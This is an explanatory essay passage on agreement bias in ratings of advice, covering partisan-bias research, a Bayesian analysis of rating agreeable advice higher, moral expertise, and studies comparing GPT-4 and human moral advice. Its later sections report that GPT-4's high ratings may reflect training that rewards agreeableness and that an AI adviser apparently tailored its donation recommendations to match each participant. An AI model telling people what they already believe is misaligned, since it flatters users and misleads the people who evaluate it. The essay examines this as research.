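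The supplementary tables report these influences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 80% of people call an argument strong, the odds are 4. When a predictor rises by one unit, the odds are multiplied by its odds ratio. In the simpler model for the first study, the odds ratio for logical quality was 1.5. If sound and unsound arguments are one unit apart, and people call an unsound argument strong half the time, they would call a comparable sound one strong about 60% of the time.

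Believing in climate change should raise ratings of arguments on one side and lower them on the other, so the relevant figures measure how much each predictor's effect differs between the two directions. They are 16.1 for belief and 2.3 for party. Suppose again that the two directions are one unit apart, and that each effect divides evenly between them. One extra unit of belief would then multiply the odds of calling a supporting argument strong by four and divide the odds for an opposing argument by four, moving the chances from 50% to 80% and 20%. Among people with the same belief, one extra unit of party would move the chances only to 60% and 40%.

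In this model, one unit of belief has the same effect as about 3.4 units of party. This is a safer comparison than dividing one ratio by the other, which would wrongly suggest that belief matters seven times as much as party. Each ratio depends on the unit of its scale, and if the researchers had counted belief in half-units, the 16 would have been a 4. In a fuller model, which lets the effects vary from person to person and from argument to argument, the ratios are 10.0 and 3.7, and one unit of belief equals about 1.7 units of party. Belief still has the larger effect unless people are much more spread out on the party scale than on the belief scale, but the margin is smaller than the first pair of ratios suggests.

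For a second set of items in the tables, the ratio in the simpler model was 4.4 for belief and 0.77 for party. A ratio below 1 means that party, with belief held constant, pushed ratings in the opposite direction. So the separate effect of party seems to depend a good deal on the items used, while the effect of belief is large in all of these models.

Holding belief constant also hides some of the effect of loyalty. Someone may have started to doubt climate change twenty years ago because everyone on their side did. If that doubt now lowers their rating of an argument, the drop counts as an effect of belief in the model, even though the belief came from loyalty. This matters a great deal for explaining polarization but hardly at all for correcting a set of ratings, since the recorded belief captures the influence whatever its origin.

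The second study tests loyalty more directly because the researchers changed the situation instead of relying on differences between people. They placed some of the arguments in a hostile partisan context. If people rate arguments to protect their side, the hostility should have increased partisan bias, but it didn't. People also relied less on their prior beliefs, because they gave lower ratings to arguments they agreed with. On one set of items, the ratio for belief fell from about 17 to about 6.5. Perhaps people disliked the tone and rated the argument lower for it, whichever side it was on.

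Kim found that hostile contexts made partisans less responsive to evidence, which fits the loyalty explanation better. Those experiments tested whether people changed their factual beliefs and attitudes about Obama and the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. The two results are compatible if hostility makes people resist evidence without making them rate their own side's arguments more generously. Neither result is good evidence that loyalty accounts for most of the agreement effect in ratings.

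### Are liberals and conservatives equally affected?

Whatever its cause, the effect was similar in size for American liberals and conservatives when *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier experiments. The average correlation between political agreement and favourable ratings was 0.245, which corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between ratings of welcome and unwelcome information. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and the difference was not significant.

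*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants, defines partisan bias as the tendency to rate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's "political beliefs or allegiances". This definition covers both prior belief and political loyalty. The meta-analysis is good evidence that their combined effect is real and moderately large, but it cannot show how much of that effect comes from loyalty.

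Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. Researchers had not chosen the issues, procedures and materials in the 51 experiments to compare left and right, and Baron and Jost thought those choices were systematically skewed. If an experimenter chooses issues likely to provoke both sides, both will look biased, and the average will reveal little about issues that mainly provoke one side. They also objected that the experiments measured rational updating from prior beliefs instead of bias, which is a dispute about what counts as an error.

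Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered a wide variety of issues at the centre of current political conflict and compared both sides fairly. They remained confident that they had summarized the experiments correctly, but agreed that their findings "do not settle the ideological symmetry debate". That seems right, because the two sides can be equally biased on average while one is more biased on particular topics, and Baron and Jost's objection to the selection of issues is hard to answer by counting more of the same experiments.

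For a rating study, what counts is whether the effects cancel. Let *d*₁ be the agreement effect among raters who favour the first piece of advice, and *d*₂ the effect among those who favour the second. With *p* and *Q* as before, the gap between the two average scores is

*Q* + *p* × *d*₁ − (1 − *p*) × *d*₂.

On an evenly divided panel this becomes *Q* + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so half of any difference between the two sides remains in the result. If the averages in the meta-analysis applied, that remainder would be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to matter. On a single case it could be much larger. Suppose an argument about gun ownership shifts one side's ratings by two points and the other's by one. An evenly divided panel will then favour the first side's advice by half a point, although the two texts are equally good.

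### Cases with no party line

Party loyalty does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the choose-and-rate experiments with moral dilemmas, participants favoured reasons for their own choice even though they had no party to defend. If loyalty alone shifted the ratings, Ruth and Omar should give both pieces of advice about unappealing dinners much the same score, because parties have no policy on the subject.

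An agreement effect can therefore occur without party loyalty, but prior belief may not be the only cause, because people have other things to protect. Someone who has just chosen an option may want to look consistent. A nurse may defend the customs of the profession, and a son may resent advice that implies his mother treated him badly. Researchers seldom measure these loyalties, which may be stronger in moral cases than party loyalty is in political ones because moral cases are more personal.

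The lack of a party line may still make the effect smaller on average. Raters probably hold milder views about the dinner than about abortion, and in the political experiments milder beliefs went with smaller differences in ratings. But people hold firm, opposing views on some private dilemmas, such as whether to forgive an affair or put a parent in a nursing home, and the lack of a party line would do little to reduce the effect in those cases.

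Party membership is also a poor substitute for the rater's verdict. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans think the guest should eat the meal, and that everyone scores as Ruth or Omar did. Democrats will give the advice to eat an average of 4.8, and Republicans will give it 4.2. A researcher who compares the parties may conclude from this 0.6-point gap that agreement hardly matters, when it actually raises the rating by three points. Balancing the panel by party doesn't solve the problem, because fifty Democrats and fifty Republicans can still divide 70 to 30 over the dinner.

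Advice on some seemingly private matters, such as a neighbour without immigration papers or a sister who won't vaccinate her children, may strike raters as taking a side in national politics. In these cases it makes sense to record each rater's party as well as their verdict. The preprint *The partisan penalty* tests whether people mark down the other party's reasons even when they share the stance those reasons support. If that happens with moral advice, two raters who both think a brother who gambles should get no money might still disagree about two advisers who share that view, one of whom blames the gambling industry while the other talks about personal responsibility. The raters' verdicts alone wouldn't explain that disagreement.

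## Is it a mistake to rate agreeable advice higher?

An agreement effect isn't automatically a mistake, because a rater with good grounds for a verdict has some reason to doubt advice that contradicts it. Lord, Ross and Lepper defended the students in their death penalty experiment in much the same way. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly quotes them as not objecting to people who trust a study more because it fits what they already have grounds to expect. They criticized only people who held their original view more strongly than the evidence warranted.

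### The defence step by step

Suppose Ruth does have grounds for her verdict, perhaps because she has seen how friends react when a guest turns down their cooking. The two verdicts can't both be right, so from her point of view, her grounds for eating the meal make the advice to decline more likely to be wrong. If reaching the right verdict is part of what makes advice good, she should rate that advice lower, even when it is as well written as the advice to eat.

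A critic could deny that Ruth's grounds are any good, or deny that the rating was meant to be about the right verdict. The step in between is a matter of probability, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives its size. Let *c* be Ruth's confidence in her verdict and *r* the share of cases in which the adviser is right. Assume that there are only two possible verdicts, that the adviser is equally accurate whichever is right, and that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to Ruth's. The chance that matching advice is correct is

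*cr* / [*cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)],

and the chance that contrary advice is correct is

(1 − *c*)*r* / [(1 − *c*)*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)].

Say Ruth is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If her confidence is accurate, 100 cases of this kind would turn out as follows:

| | Adviser agrees with Ruth | Adviser disagrees with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is right (80 cases) | 56 | 24 |
| Ruth is wrong (20 cases) | 6 | 14 |

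The adviser agrees with Ruth in 62 cases and is right in 56 of them, so matching advice is correct about 90% of the time. Contrary advice is correct in 14 of 38 cases, or about 37%. Ruth is right to trust the matching advice much more, even though the adviser is equally good throughout.

Disagreement should also lower Ruth's confidence from 80% to 63%, because she is right in 24 of the 38 cases in which the adviser disagrees with her. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, contrary advice would have a 69% chance of being right, and she should change her mind. Contrary advice is more likely right than wrong whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeds the rater's confidence.

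If Ruth turned these probabilities into scores from 1 to 7 in the simplest way, matching advice would get 6.4 and contrary advice 3.2. Her invented scores of 6 and 3 are therefore close to the calculated ones. A confidence of only about 62% would produce an effect of about 1.2 points, the size found in the policy experiment on the same scale. The participants in that experiment were rating reasons, not whether a verdict was correct, so the calculation doesn't show that their ratings were justified. But it does mean that we can't conclude from the size of an agreement effect alone that anyone has made a mistake.

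The idea is well established in research on reasoning. Koehler (1993) studied how prior beliefs affect scientists' judgments of evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, list that study among the cases in which people appear to revise their beliefs as they should.

### Judging the adviser by the advice

Raters often have to judge the adviser as well, for example when a researcher asks how trustworthy the advice is. A match with the rater's own view is also some evidence that the adviser is good. Suppose good advisers are right 90% of the time, poor ones are right 50% of the time, and Ruth thinks this adviser is equally likely to be either. A good adviser will agree with her when both are right (0.8 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1), for a total of 0.74. A poor adviser will agree with her half the time. After a match, the chance that the adviser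 is good is therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 0.60. After a mismatch, it is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 0.34.

These shifts are smaller than they look. Before reading anything, Ruth should think the adviser has a 70% chance of being right about the next case. That should rise to 74% after a match and fall to 64% after a mismatch. So a single verdict can justify a gap of 53 percentage points in judging whether this advice is correct, but only ten in judging how far to trust the adviser in future. A rater who gives similar scores for both is probably showing a halo effect.

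*Media Bias and Reputation*, by Gentzkow and Shapiro, builds an economic model of news on the same inference. In the model, readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is think better of it when its reports fit what they expected, and they are reasoning correctly when they do so. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off.

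### Counting the same opinion twice

Ruth's opinion about the verdict can legitimately affect her answer to "Is this advice correct?" but not her answer to "How strong is the argument?" In Bayesian terms, the strength of an argument is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone would find so good an argument if its conclusion were true, divided by the probability that they would if it were false. The ratio doesn't include the rater's prior confidence in the conclusion. The rater combines the two afterwards to judge whether the conclusion is true.

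Suppose the argument for declining the meal has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, which makes it as informative as an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Ruth starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of eating. The argument lowers her odds to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%, as before.

Now suppose she notices that the advice has only a 37% chance of being right and treats that figure as the strength of the argument. She then takes an argument for declining as evidence for eating, because an argument of that strength would be wrong more often than right. A fairly good argument against her view therefore raises her confidence that the guest should eat the meal to 87%. Her mistake is counting her prior twice, since the 37% already included it.

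Kelly makes a closely related objection to discounting evidence because it conflicts with an opinion. Suppose someone with no view on a question consults two equally reliable authorities, who disagree. If this person believes the first and then discounts the second for contradicting that belief, their final opinion depends on which authority they consulted first. Kelly takes this to refute the defence that Lord, Ross and Lepper gave. It does show that double counting is a mistake, but the objection doesn't apply to a rater who uses the prior only once, because multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order.

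On the standard Bayesian account, people's present confidence must equal their best estimate of their later confidence. Dorst describes this requirement in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, and it can serve as a test here. Before Ruth reads the advice, she expects a 62% chance of a match, which would take her confidence to 90%, and a 38% chance of a mismatch, which would take it to 63%. The weighted average is 80%, which is where she started. If she counts her prior twice, she ends at 97% after a match and 87% after a mismatch, and the average is 94%. She could then predict that reading the advice would make her more confident whatever it said. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable shifts in opinion can be rational, but does so by giving up the standard Bayesian assumptions that Ruth's defence relies on.

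### When other beliefs change the strength of an argument

Raters can disagree about the strength of an argument without counting anything twice. Jern and colleagues give the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Both reason correctly from what they see, but Alice concludes that Smith is the better player because she believes Smith has the white pieces, while Bob concludes that Jones is better because he believes Smith has the black ones.

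Two people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence only if some third factor, such as who is playing white, affects what the evidence means. If they agree on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, however different their starting opinions. Jern and colleagues showed that a suitable third factor could explain the death penalty experiment, for instance if students suspected that researchers' own opinions had influenced the studies. They don't claim that the students thought this way. They also generated random models with a suitable third factor, and people with opposing views moved further apart in only about 5% to 12% of them.

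Such a factor could affect ratings of the two invented answers about dinner. Both mention the trouble the friend has taken. Someone who thinks the friend is easily hurt will see this as a reason to eat, while someone who thinks the friend mainly wants the guest to enjoy the evening will see it as a reason to speak up. If Ruth and Omar disagree about what the friend is like, they can reasonably give the same argument different scores. A researcher could remove much of this difference by describing the friend's character in the case.

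### Looking harder for flaws

Edwards and Smith found that people search for objections mainly when they dislike a conclusion. Kelly argues that this can be legitimate and compares two versions of Cebes, who talks with Socrates about the soul in one of Plato's dialogues. Cebes is sure that people don't have immortal souls, and Socrates offers an argument that they do. One Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, and doesn't look for it. The other also expects a flaw, so he studies the argument more closely and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses.

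Kelly thinks the Cebes who finds the flaw has done nothing wrong. Cebes's prior belief explains why he looked for a flaw, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it. The Cebes who rejects the argument without finding a flaw usually isn't justified. Kelly allows exceptions, such as the Greeks who heard Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible and rightly concluded that something was wrong with them, even though they couldn't say what. Some moral arguments deserve the same response. A rater who can't find the bad premise in a clever argument for torturing people for fun can still reasonably give it a low score, but few of the dilemmas in rating studies are that clear.

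The uneven search still causes a problem. If Ruth examines only the advice she dislikes, her low score for it may be accurate while her high score for the advice she likes is too generous. Over many arguments, she will learn the weaknesses of the other side's case much better than those of her own. Kelly compares this to hearing about a man, Leopold, from someone who passes on only the bad news. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn that your informant is selective, and then you should revise your opinion. Likewise, people who know that they look harder for flaws on one side should be less confident in the views this has favored.

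### Confidence that nobody has earned

The calculation assumed that Ruth's 80% confidence was accurate. If she feels 80% sure but is right about such cases only half the time, the adviser is right 70% of the time whether they agree with her or not. Her estimate of 0.90 is then much too high and her estimate of 0.37 much too low, although her arithmetic is correct.

A divided panel suggests that raters are overconfident. Suppose 70 raters think the guest should eat the meal, 30 think the guest should decline, and all of them are 80% confident. At most 70 of the 100 are right. If the cases in a study typically divide people like this, the raters are overconfident as a group, and an outsider can tell without knowing which side is right.

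Weather forecasters can discover that they are overconfident by counting how often it rains on the days they gave an 80% chance, but nobody can check moral verdicts this way. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the hosts asked McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, how people could identify a moral expert. She answered that we can judge forecasters by the weather, shoemakers by their shoes and people who give directions by whether we get lost. But to judge between two moral philosophers who disagree, we have to use our own moral judgment, which isn't an independent check.

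Pierson pointed out that people with poor moral judgment will choose experts who share it, whereas people with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one. To illustrate with the earlier numbers, suppose Ruth's verdicts are right only 30% of the time, although she believes the figure is 80%. A good adviser will agree with her in only 34% of cases and a poor one in 50%, so a match should lower the chance that the adviser is good from 0.50 to about 0.40. Ruth will instead raise her estimate to 0.60, and each new match will make her more certain that the adviser is good.

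In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports less when readers later receive independent evidence of what happened. *Spin Cycle*, a Chicago Booth article about the model, explains that a newspaper has a stronger incentive to tell the truth when the truth is more likely to come out. The truth about a moral question seldom comes out in a form that both sides accept, so there is little to correct a rater who rewards agreement.

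### The problem of identifying moral experts

Raters would not have to rely on their own verdicts if they knew which advisers were moral experts. Ruth defers to her doctor about a rash even when the diagnosis surprises her, but in ethics she faces what philosophers call the credentials problem. To check whether someone gives correct moral advice, she would already have to know the correct answers, and then she would hardly need the advice. Schuster and Kilov cite the philosopher Michael Cholbi on the difficulty of identifying moral experts, and add that it would remain even if everyone agreed on what moral expertise was.

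Qualifications don't help much in choosing a moral adviser. The philosopher Peter Singer proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to reflect. McGrath replied that any student who paid attention in an introductory course would nearly meet these conditions, and that professors who meet all of them still disagree about nearly everything. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that experts can't give expert advice without knowledge of moral theory. If that means knowledge of the right theory, a lay person would have to decide which theory is right before choosing an adviser.

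Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, explains how McGrath drew a more radical conclusion from the same problem. When people disagree about a moral question and nobody can identify the experts, each side has as much reason to think itself mistaken as to think the other side mistaken. Sherman combines this with the view that we should give the opinions of equally reliable people about as much weight as our own. If that is right, Ruth should be close to 50% confident, rather than 80%, about a case on which people are evenly divided. At 50%, the calculation gives matching and contrary advice the same score, so the defence of the agreement effect would fail for the contested cases that researchers like to use.

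Giving everyone's moral views equal weight would make people humble towards one another, but it would leave popular opinion unquestioned. Sherman tentatively believes that there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, and notes that most Americans in a Gallup poll thought it was morally wrong. Under equal weighting, Sherman would have to become confident that cloning is wrong, rather than just less sure that it isn't.

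### Ways around the problem

Sherman replies that we can sometimes tell who is more likely to be mistaken without knowing who the experts are. People who rely on false information, bad arguments or a financial interest are less likely to be right, in ethics as elsewhere. McGrath accepted that abolitionists had good reason to distrust opponents whose judgment was skewed by money from the slave trade, but doubted that anyone could point to a current controversy in which one side is so clearly compromised. Sherman tentatively offers same-sex marriage and equality between men and women as examples. In a rating study, this reply would justify giving less weight to a landlord's verdict on whether to evict a struggling tenant. It wouldn't justify giving less weight to Ruth's or Omar's verdict, because they have nothing to gain and know the same facts.

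McGrath suggests using a kind of track record to judge who is right. If you have often disagreed with a friend and usually come to accept their view after more thought, the friend is probably more likely to be right about your present disagreements too. This check still depends on your later judgment, and the friend may simply be persuasive. But it is closer to reflective endorsement than a score given minutes after reading is, because it uses what people accept after they have had time to think.

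Some evidence also comes from outside anyone's opinions. McGrath mentions that unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust, and that moral theorists would be easier to trust if they came to agree. Similarly, one might look at how people fare after following an adviser's suggestions. Such evidence is weak for a single case, because deciding whether the guest and the friend ended up better off can raise the same moral question.

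Much everyday advice depends partly on ordinary facts, and an adviser's reliability is easier to check on those. McGrath distinguishes deferring to people because they know more facts from deferring to them because their moral judgment is better. An adviser who knows how employers usually treat staff who report a colleague for drinking may deserve a high score from raters on both sides of the question. Sliwa goes further and argues that relying on moral testimony is no stranger in principle than relying on testimony about geography. McGrath also sees no objection in principle, so the remaining difficulty is the practical one of knowing whom to rely on.

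Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, avoids that difficulty. Moral philosophers can supply valid arguments and show what a theory would commit people to, without expecting anyone to accept their verdicts. People can check whether an argument is valid even if they reject its conclusion, so an adviser could earn a good reputation for this work among people who disagree.

### What reasonable raters tell a researcher

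Suppose none of the objections applied to a panel. Every rater has good reason to be 80% confident in their own view, counts that confidence only once, and correctly believes that each adviser is right 70% of the time. Seventy raters think the guest should eat the meal and thirty think the guest should decline. If they report how likely each piece of advice is to be correct, the advice to eat averages 0.74 and the advice to decline averages 0.53.

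On a seven-point scale, that is a gap of about 1.3 points between advisers who are assumed to be equally good. The gap comes entirely from the 70 to 30 split, even though nobody on the panel has made an error of reasoning.

Ruth would be foolish to ignore what she already believes when deciding what to do about tonight's dinner. But a researcher who wants to know which advice people would accept after careful thought needs information that the raters' first opinions don't contain, so a score that favors advice they already agree with is biased for that purpose. Their opinions would be better evidence if they had discussed the case for weeks, but then the researcher could ask for their verdicts directly, and the ratings would still add nothing.

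## Did the studies that compared AI and human moral advice account for agreement?

The two best-known comparisons, by Aharoni and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues, did not account for agreement. Neither team asked raters for their own verdicts before showing them the answers. In both studies the AI did at least as well as the human, and the published scores alone can't show how much of that came from agreement.

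Both teams tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. The results are out of date as evidence of what AI can do, but the designs still matter because researchers collect ratings of newer models in much the same way.

### How a popular verdict raises an AI's score

An AI gains from agreement if it reaches the raters' own verdicts more often than the human adviser does. Let *a* be the average share of raters who already hold the AI's verdict, and *h* the average share who already hold the human's. With *Q* and *d* as before, the AI's lead in the ratings is

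*Q* + *d* × (*a* − *h*).

If both advisers reach the same verdict in every case, *a* equals *h* and agreement favours neither of them, however large *d* is. If both advisers had told the guest to eat the dinner, Ruth would have liked both verdicts and Omar would have liked neither. Raters could still prefer one adviser's advice for its reasons, tone or length.

Models tend to reach popular verdicts. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), they agreed with human annotators' quick vote on 62% to 88% of 100 dilemmas, depending on the model. In its report on the study by Aharoni and colleagues, the British magazine *The Psychologist* suggested that if models learn mainly from Western literature and media, their answers will probably fit generally accepted moral positions, which people may find more persuasive.

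Agreement favors the AI only if it gives the popular verdict more often than human advisers do. Suppose 80% of raters think an act is wrong, and the human answers come from people like them. A model that always calls the act wrong matches 80% of raters. The human answers call it wrong only 80% of the time, so a random answer matches a random rater with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The model is 12 percentage points ahead because it never gives the minority verdict. A model that gave the majority verdict in only 62% of such cases would match 57% of raters on average, putting it behind the human answers.

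A human expert who reaches an unpopular verdict after careful thought could lose by much more. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to crowd ratings of the column *The Ethicist* on similar grounds. A rater who reads quickly may struggle to accept an answer that the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, reached after long thought. Marcus saw no reason to treat the crowd's average as more reliable than Appiah's judgment.

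### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each pair about whether a particular act was wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as shooting a dog, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage and GPT-4 the other, but participants didn't know that a computer was involved. The passages resemble advice in that they give moral judgments with reasons, but they leave out practical suggestions.

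For each of the ten questions, participants chose one passage or said they had no preference. For the seven questions with a significant difference, the table shows how many more times out of ten the average participant chose GPT-4 than the student.

| Question | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
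| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |

A lead of 2.1 means that someone with a preference in every pair would agree with GPT-4 about six times and with the student about four times. Participants saw no significant difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

Participants agreed more with GPT-4, but they answered after reading the passages, which may have persuaded some of them. The question, "Which response do you agree with more?", also covers both the verdict and the reasons, so two people who both thought the act was wrong could still answer differently.

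Removing the agreement question from the overall quality score would reduce GPT-4's average lead only from about 1.3 to 1.2. The larger worry is a halo effect, in which agreeing with the advice may have raised participants' ratings on the other questions too. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers to the ten questions were, was 0.824, but alpha rises with the number of questions. For ten questions, 0.824 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.32 between any two, so participants were not just giving the same answer ten times. GPT-4's lead was also larger for intelligence than for agreement, which would be odd if agreement were the only source of both leads.

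The article prints one pair of passages in full, about a man who robs a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. Both passages call the robbery wrong, so a preference between them has to come from the reasons or the writing. GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, while the student wrote about a hard-working person losing money to someone else's addiction. A published reply attributes GPT-4's success to its style, which may explain a preference in a pair like this.

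GPT-4 and the students probably agreed about the other serious cases too, since few people defend arson or running up charges on someone else's credit card. They had more room to disagree about the conventions, such as whether a man may wear a skirt to the office. If different verdicts had produced GPT-4's lead, the lead should have been larger for the conventions. It was larger for the moral transgressions, which suggests that raters' agreement with the verdict explains rather little of it. This evidence is indirect, though. The students may have given the more popular verdict on some of the conventions, and agreement would then have reduced GPT-4's lead there.

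The researchers also chose the human passages partly by agreement. They collected answers from 68 students, and two raters picked the best ones using several criteria, including how much the rater agreed with the answer. The researchers didn't select among GPT-4's answers in this way, but kept its first answer to each question. If the two raters held ordinary views, their selection gave the students an advantage with participants, and GPT-4 won despite it. If their views were unusual, they may have passed over student answers that the public would have liked better.

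### GPT-4 and *The Ethicist*

In a harder test, Meincke and colleagues compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's published answers to 20 dilemmas from his column. The pilot study's three panels were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some participants rated single answers for usefulness, and others chose the more useful of two answers to the same dilemma, one from each source. Participants weren't told which answers came from the AI.

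Participants chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The online panel chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%, but only the online panel's preference was statistically significant on its own. The experts' result is very uncertain because only 11 of them made these choices. Their true rate of choosing GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

In the reported procedure, participants never say what they would do themselves. The instructions may even have encouraged them to use their own verdicts. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier working paper on the pilot, explains that raters judged the advice as if they were facing the dilemma. One letter came from a man who had kept a trust fund paying $25,000 a month secret from his spouse for their whole marriage. GPT-4 told him that the secret breached trust and encouraged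 him to be open about it. A rater who imagines being in his place and thinks "I'd have to confess" will probably find that advice useful.

Whether this helped GPT-4 depends on how often Appiah reached a different verdict. The dilemmas left room for disagreement. One reader asked whether to pay admission at a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans, and a young couple asked whether it was right to have children given climate change.

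Even if the two advisers gave equally good advice, a modest amount of disagreement between them could produce the observed preference for GPT-4. Suppose they differed on ten of the 20 dilemmas, 70% of raters sided with GPT-4 each time, and raters chose the advice matching their own verdict 85% of the time. Raters would then choose GPT-4's advice 64% of the time on those ten dilemmas. If they split evenly on the other ten, they would choose it 57% of the time overall, the same figure as in the pilot. In the main study, participants who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time, and five such dilemmas would account for nearly all of that lead.

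These invented numbers assume that GPT-4 gave the popular verdict every time, which favors the agreement explanation. If GPT-4 gave the popular verdict on seven of the ten and Appiah gave it on three, GPT-4 would win only about 53% overall. So agreement could account for the whole preference only if GPT-4 was consistently on the popular side.

GPT-4 and Appiah nearly tied when raters scored single answers. GPT-4 averaged 0.11 points higher on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). This doesn't show that their advice was equally good, because agreement could have affected the ratings. If the two disagreed in ten cases, 70% of raters sided with GPT-4 in those cases, and agreeing with an answer raised its rating by 1.2 points, agreement would add 0.24 points to GPT-4's average lead. Appiah's advice could then be 0.13 points better and GPT-4 would still score 0.11 points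 higher.

An adviser can also avoid contradicting anyone's prior verdict by not giving a clear one. Meincke and colleagues noticed something like this in four dilemmas, including one about people who claim a spot on the beach and leave. Appiah said plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Vagueness doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4. On these four dilemmas, participants who read both answers with the sources labelled chose the AI less often than other participants who picked an adviser before seeing any advice. The four dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest, so vagueness may not be why the AI was chosen less often.

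Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledged that averaging scores across raters penalizes controversial advice, and that GPT-4's high ratings might result from training that rewards agreeableness. They suggested that two opposed answers, one rated 1 and the other 7, might help an advice-seeker more than a single answer rated 5 that confirms what the average person already thinks, even though the pair's average rating would be lower, at 4.

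Meincke and colleagues describe a similar result by Dillion and colleagues. Raters in that study found GPT-4o's advice more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people, and they also preferred it to Appiah's. The correctness ratings are especially open to agreement bias.

### Studies that recorded more of what raters thought

*A moral Turing test* came closer to separating the verdict from the reasons. The study used 60 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas, and collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, which predates GPT-4. New participants then rated their agreement with each verdict and its justification separately. But the study averaged the two answers and didn't ask participants for their own verdicts beforehand, which limits what it can show about agreement bias.

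Participants agreed with the newer version, davinci-003, more than with people on "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. The researchers suggest that the model's answers may have seemed better reasoned. But those answers also approved of such acts less often than people's answers did. If most participants disapproved too, the model's answers would have received more agreement just because they matched the participants' view more often, as in the example with 80% of raters. Consistent with this explanation, participants tended to disagree with justifications containing words such as "save" and "lives", which often accompany approval of sacrificing one person for several, and to agree with those containing "murder".

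The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older version's answers to look more human, with shorter sentences and a few typos. Participants then showed no preference for the AI in personal dilemmas, and the researchers took this as a sign that the quality of the language matters. However, the preference for the older version had not been significant before the rewrite, and the researchers did not rewrite davinci-003's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether style or verdict made davinci-003 popular.

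Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, did record verdicts before giving advice. They asked 62 American military cadets, who had worked with a robot or human assistant for three months, to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. The cadets chose one of five options, read the assistant's advice to minimize total deaths, and chose again. Thirty changed their answer, with almost the same proportion for the robot (49%) as for the human (48%). When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 changed again.

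Tossell and colleagues measured how much the advice changed the cadets' minds but not how good the cadets thought it was, so the experiment gives no estimate of the agreement effect. It does show how unreliable a verdict collected after the advice can be as a record of what someone thought before it. People reading anonymous passages about armed robbery would presumably change their minds less, because the cadets knew their assistants well and faced an unusually hard choice.

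One recent study, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, recorded both participants' initial opinions and their ratings of the advice. Participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They stated a provisional amount, discussed it by text chat with GPT-5.5 or another person, and then made a final decision. They rated the AI's advice as much better than the human advice, by 0.89 standard deviations. They also thought it was closer to their initial opinion and more reassuring about it, by 0.63 standard deviations.

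The AI and the human advisers recommended almost the same amount on average, £36.70 and £35.90. Agreement could still explain the AI's higher ratings, because similar averages don't show how often each adviser recommended what the participant already wanted to give. Suppose one participant wants to give £10 and another £60. An adviser who recommends £10 to the first and £60 to the second matches both, while an adviser who recommends the reverse matches neither, yet both recommend £35 on average. The AI seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to, because it recommended giving away the full £97 in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it directly.

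The AI also wrote much more than the human advisers, about 525 words per conversation compared with about 65, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Participants may have rated its advice higher because it agreed with them, because it was more thorough, or both. The provisional amounts could help separate these explanations, but the published analysis uses them to predict final donations and doesn't adjust the quality ratings for them.

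## Do people rate AI advice higher when it sides with them?

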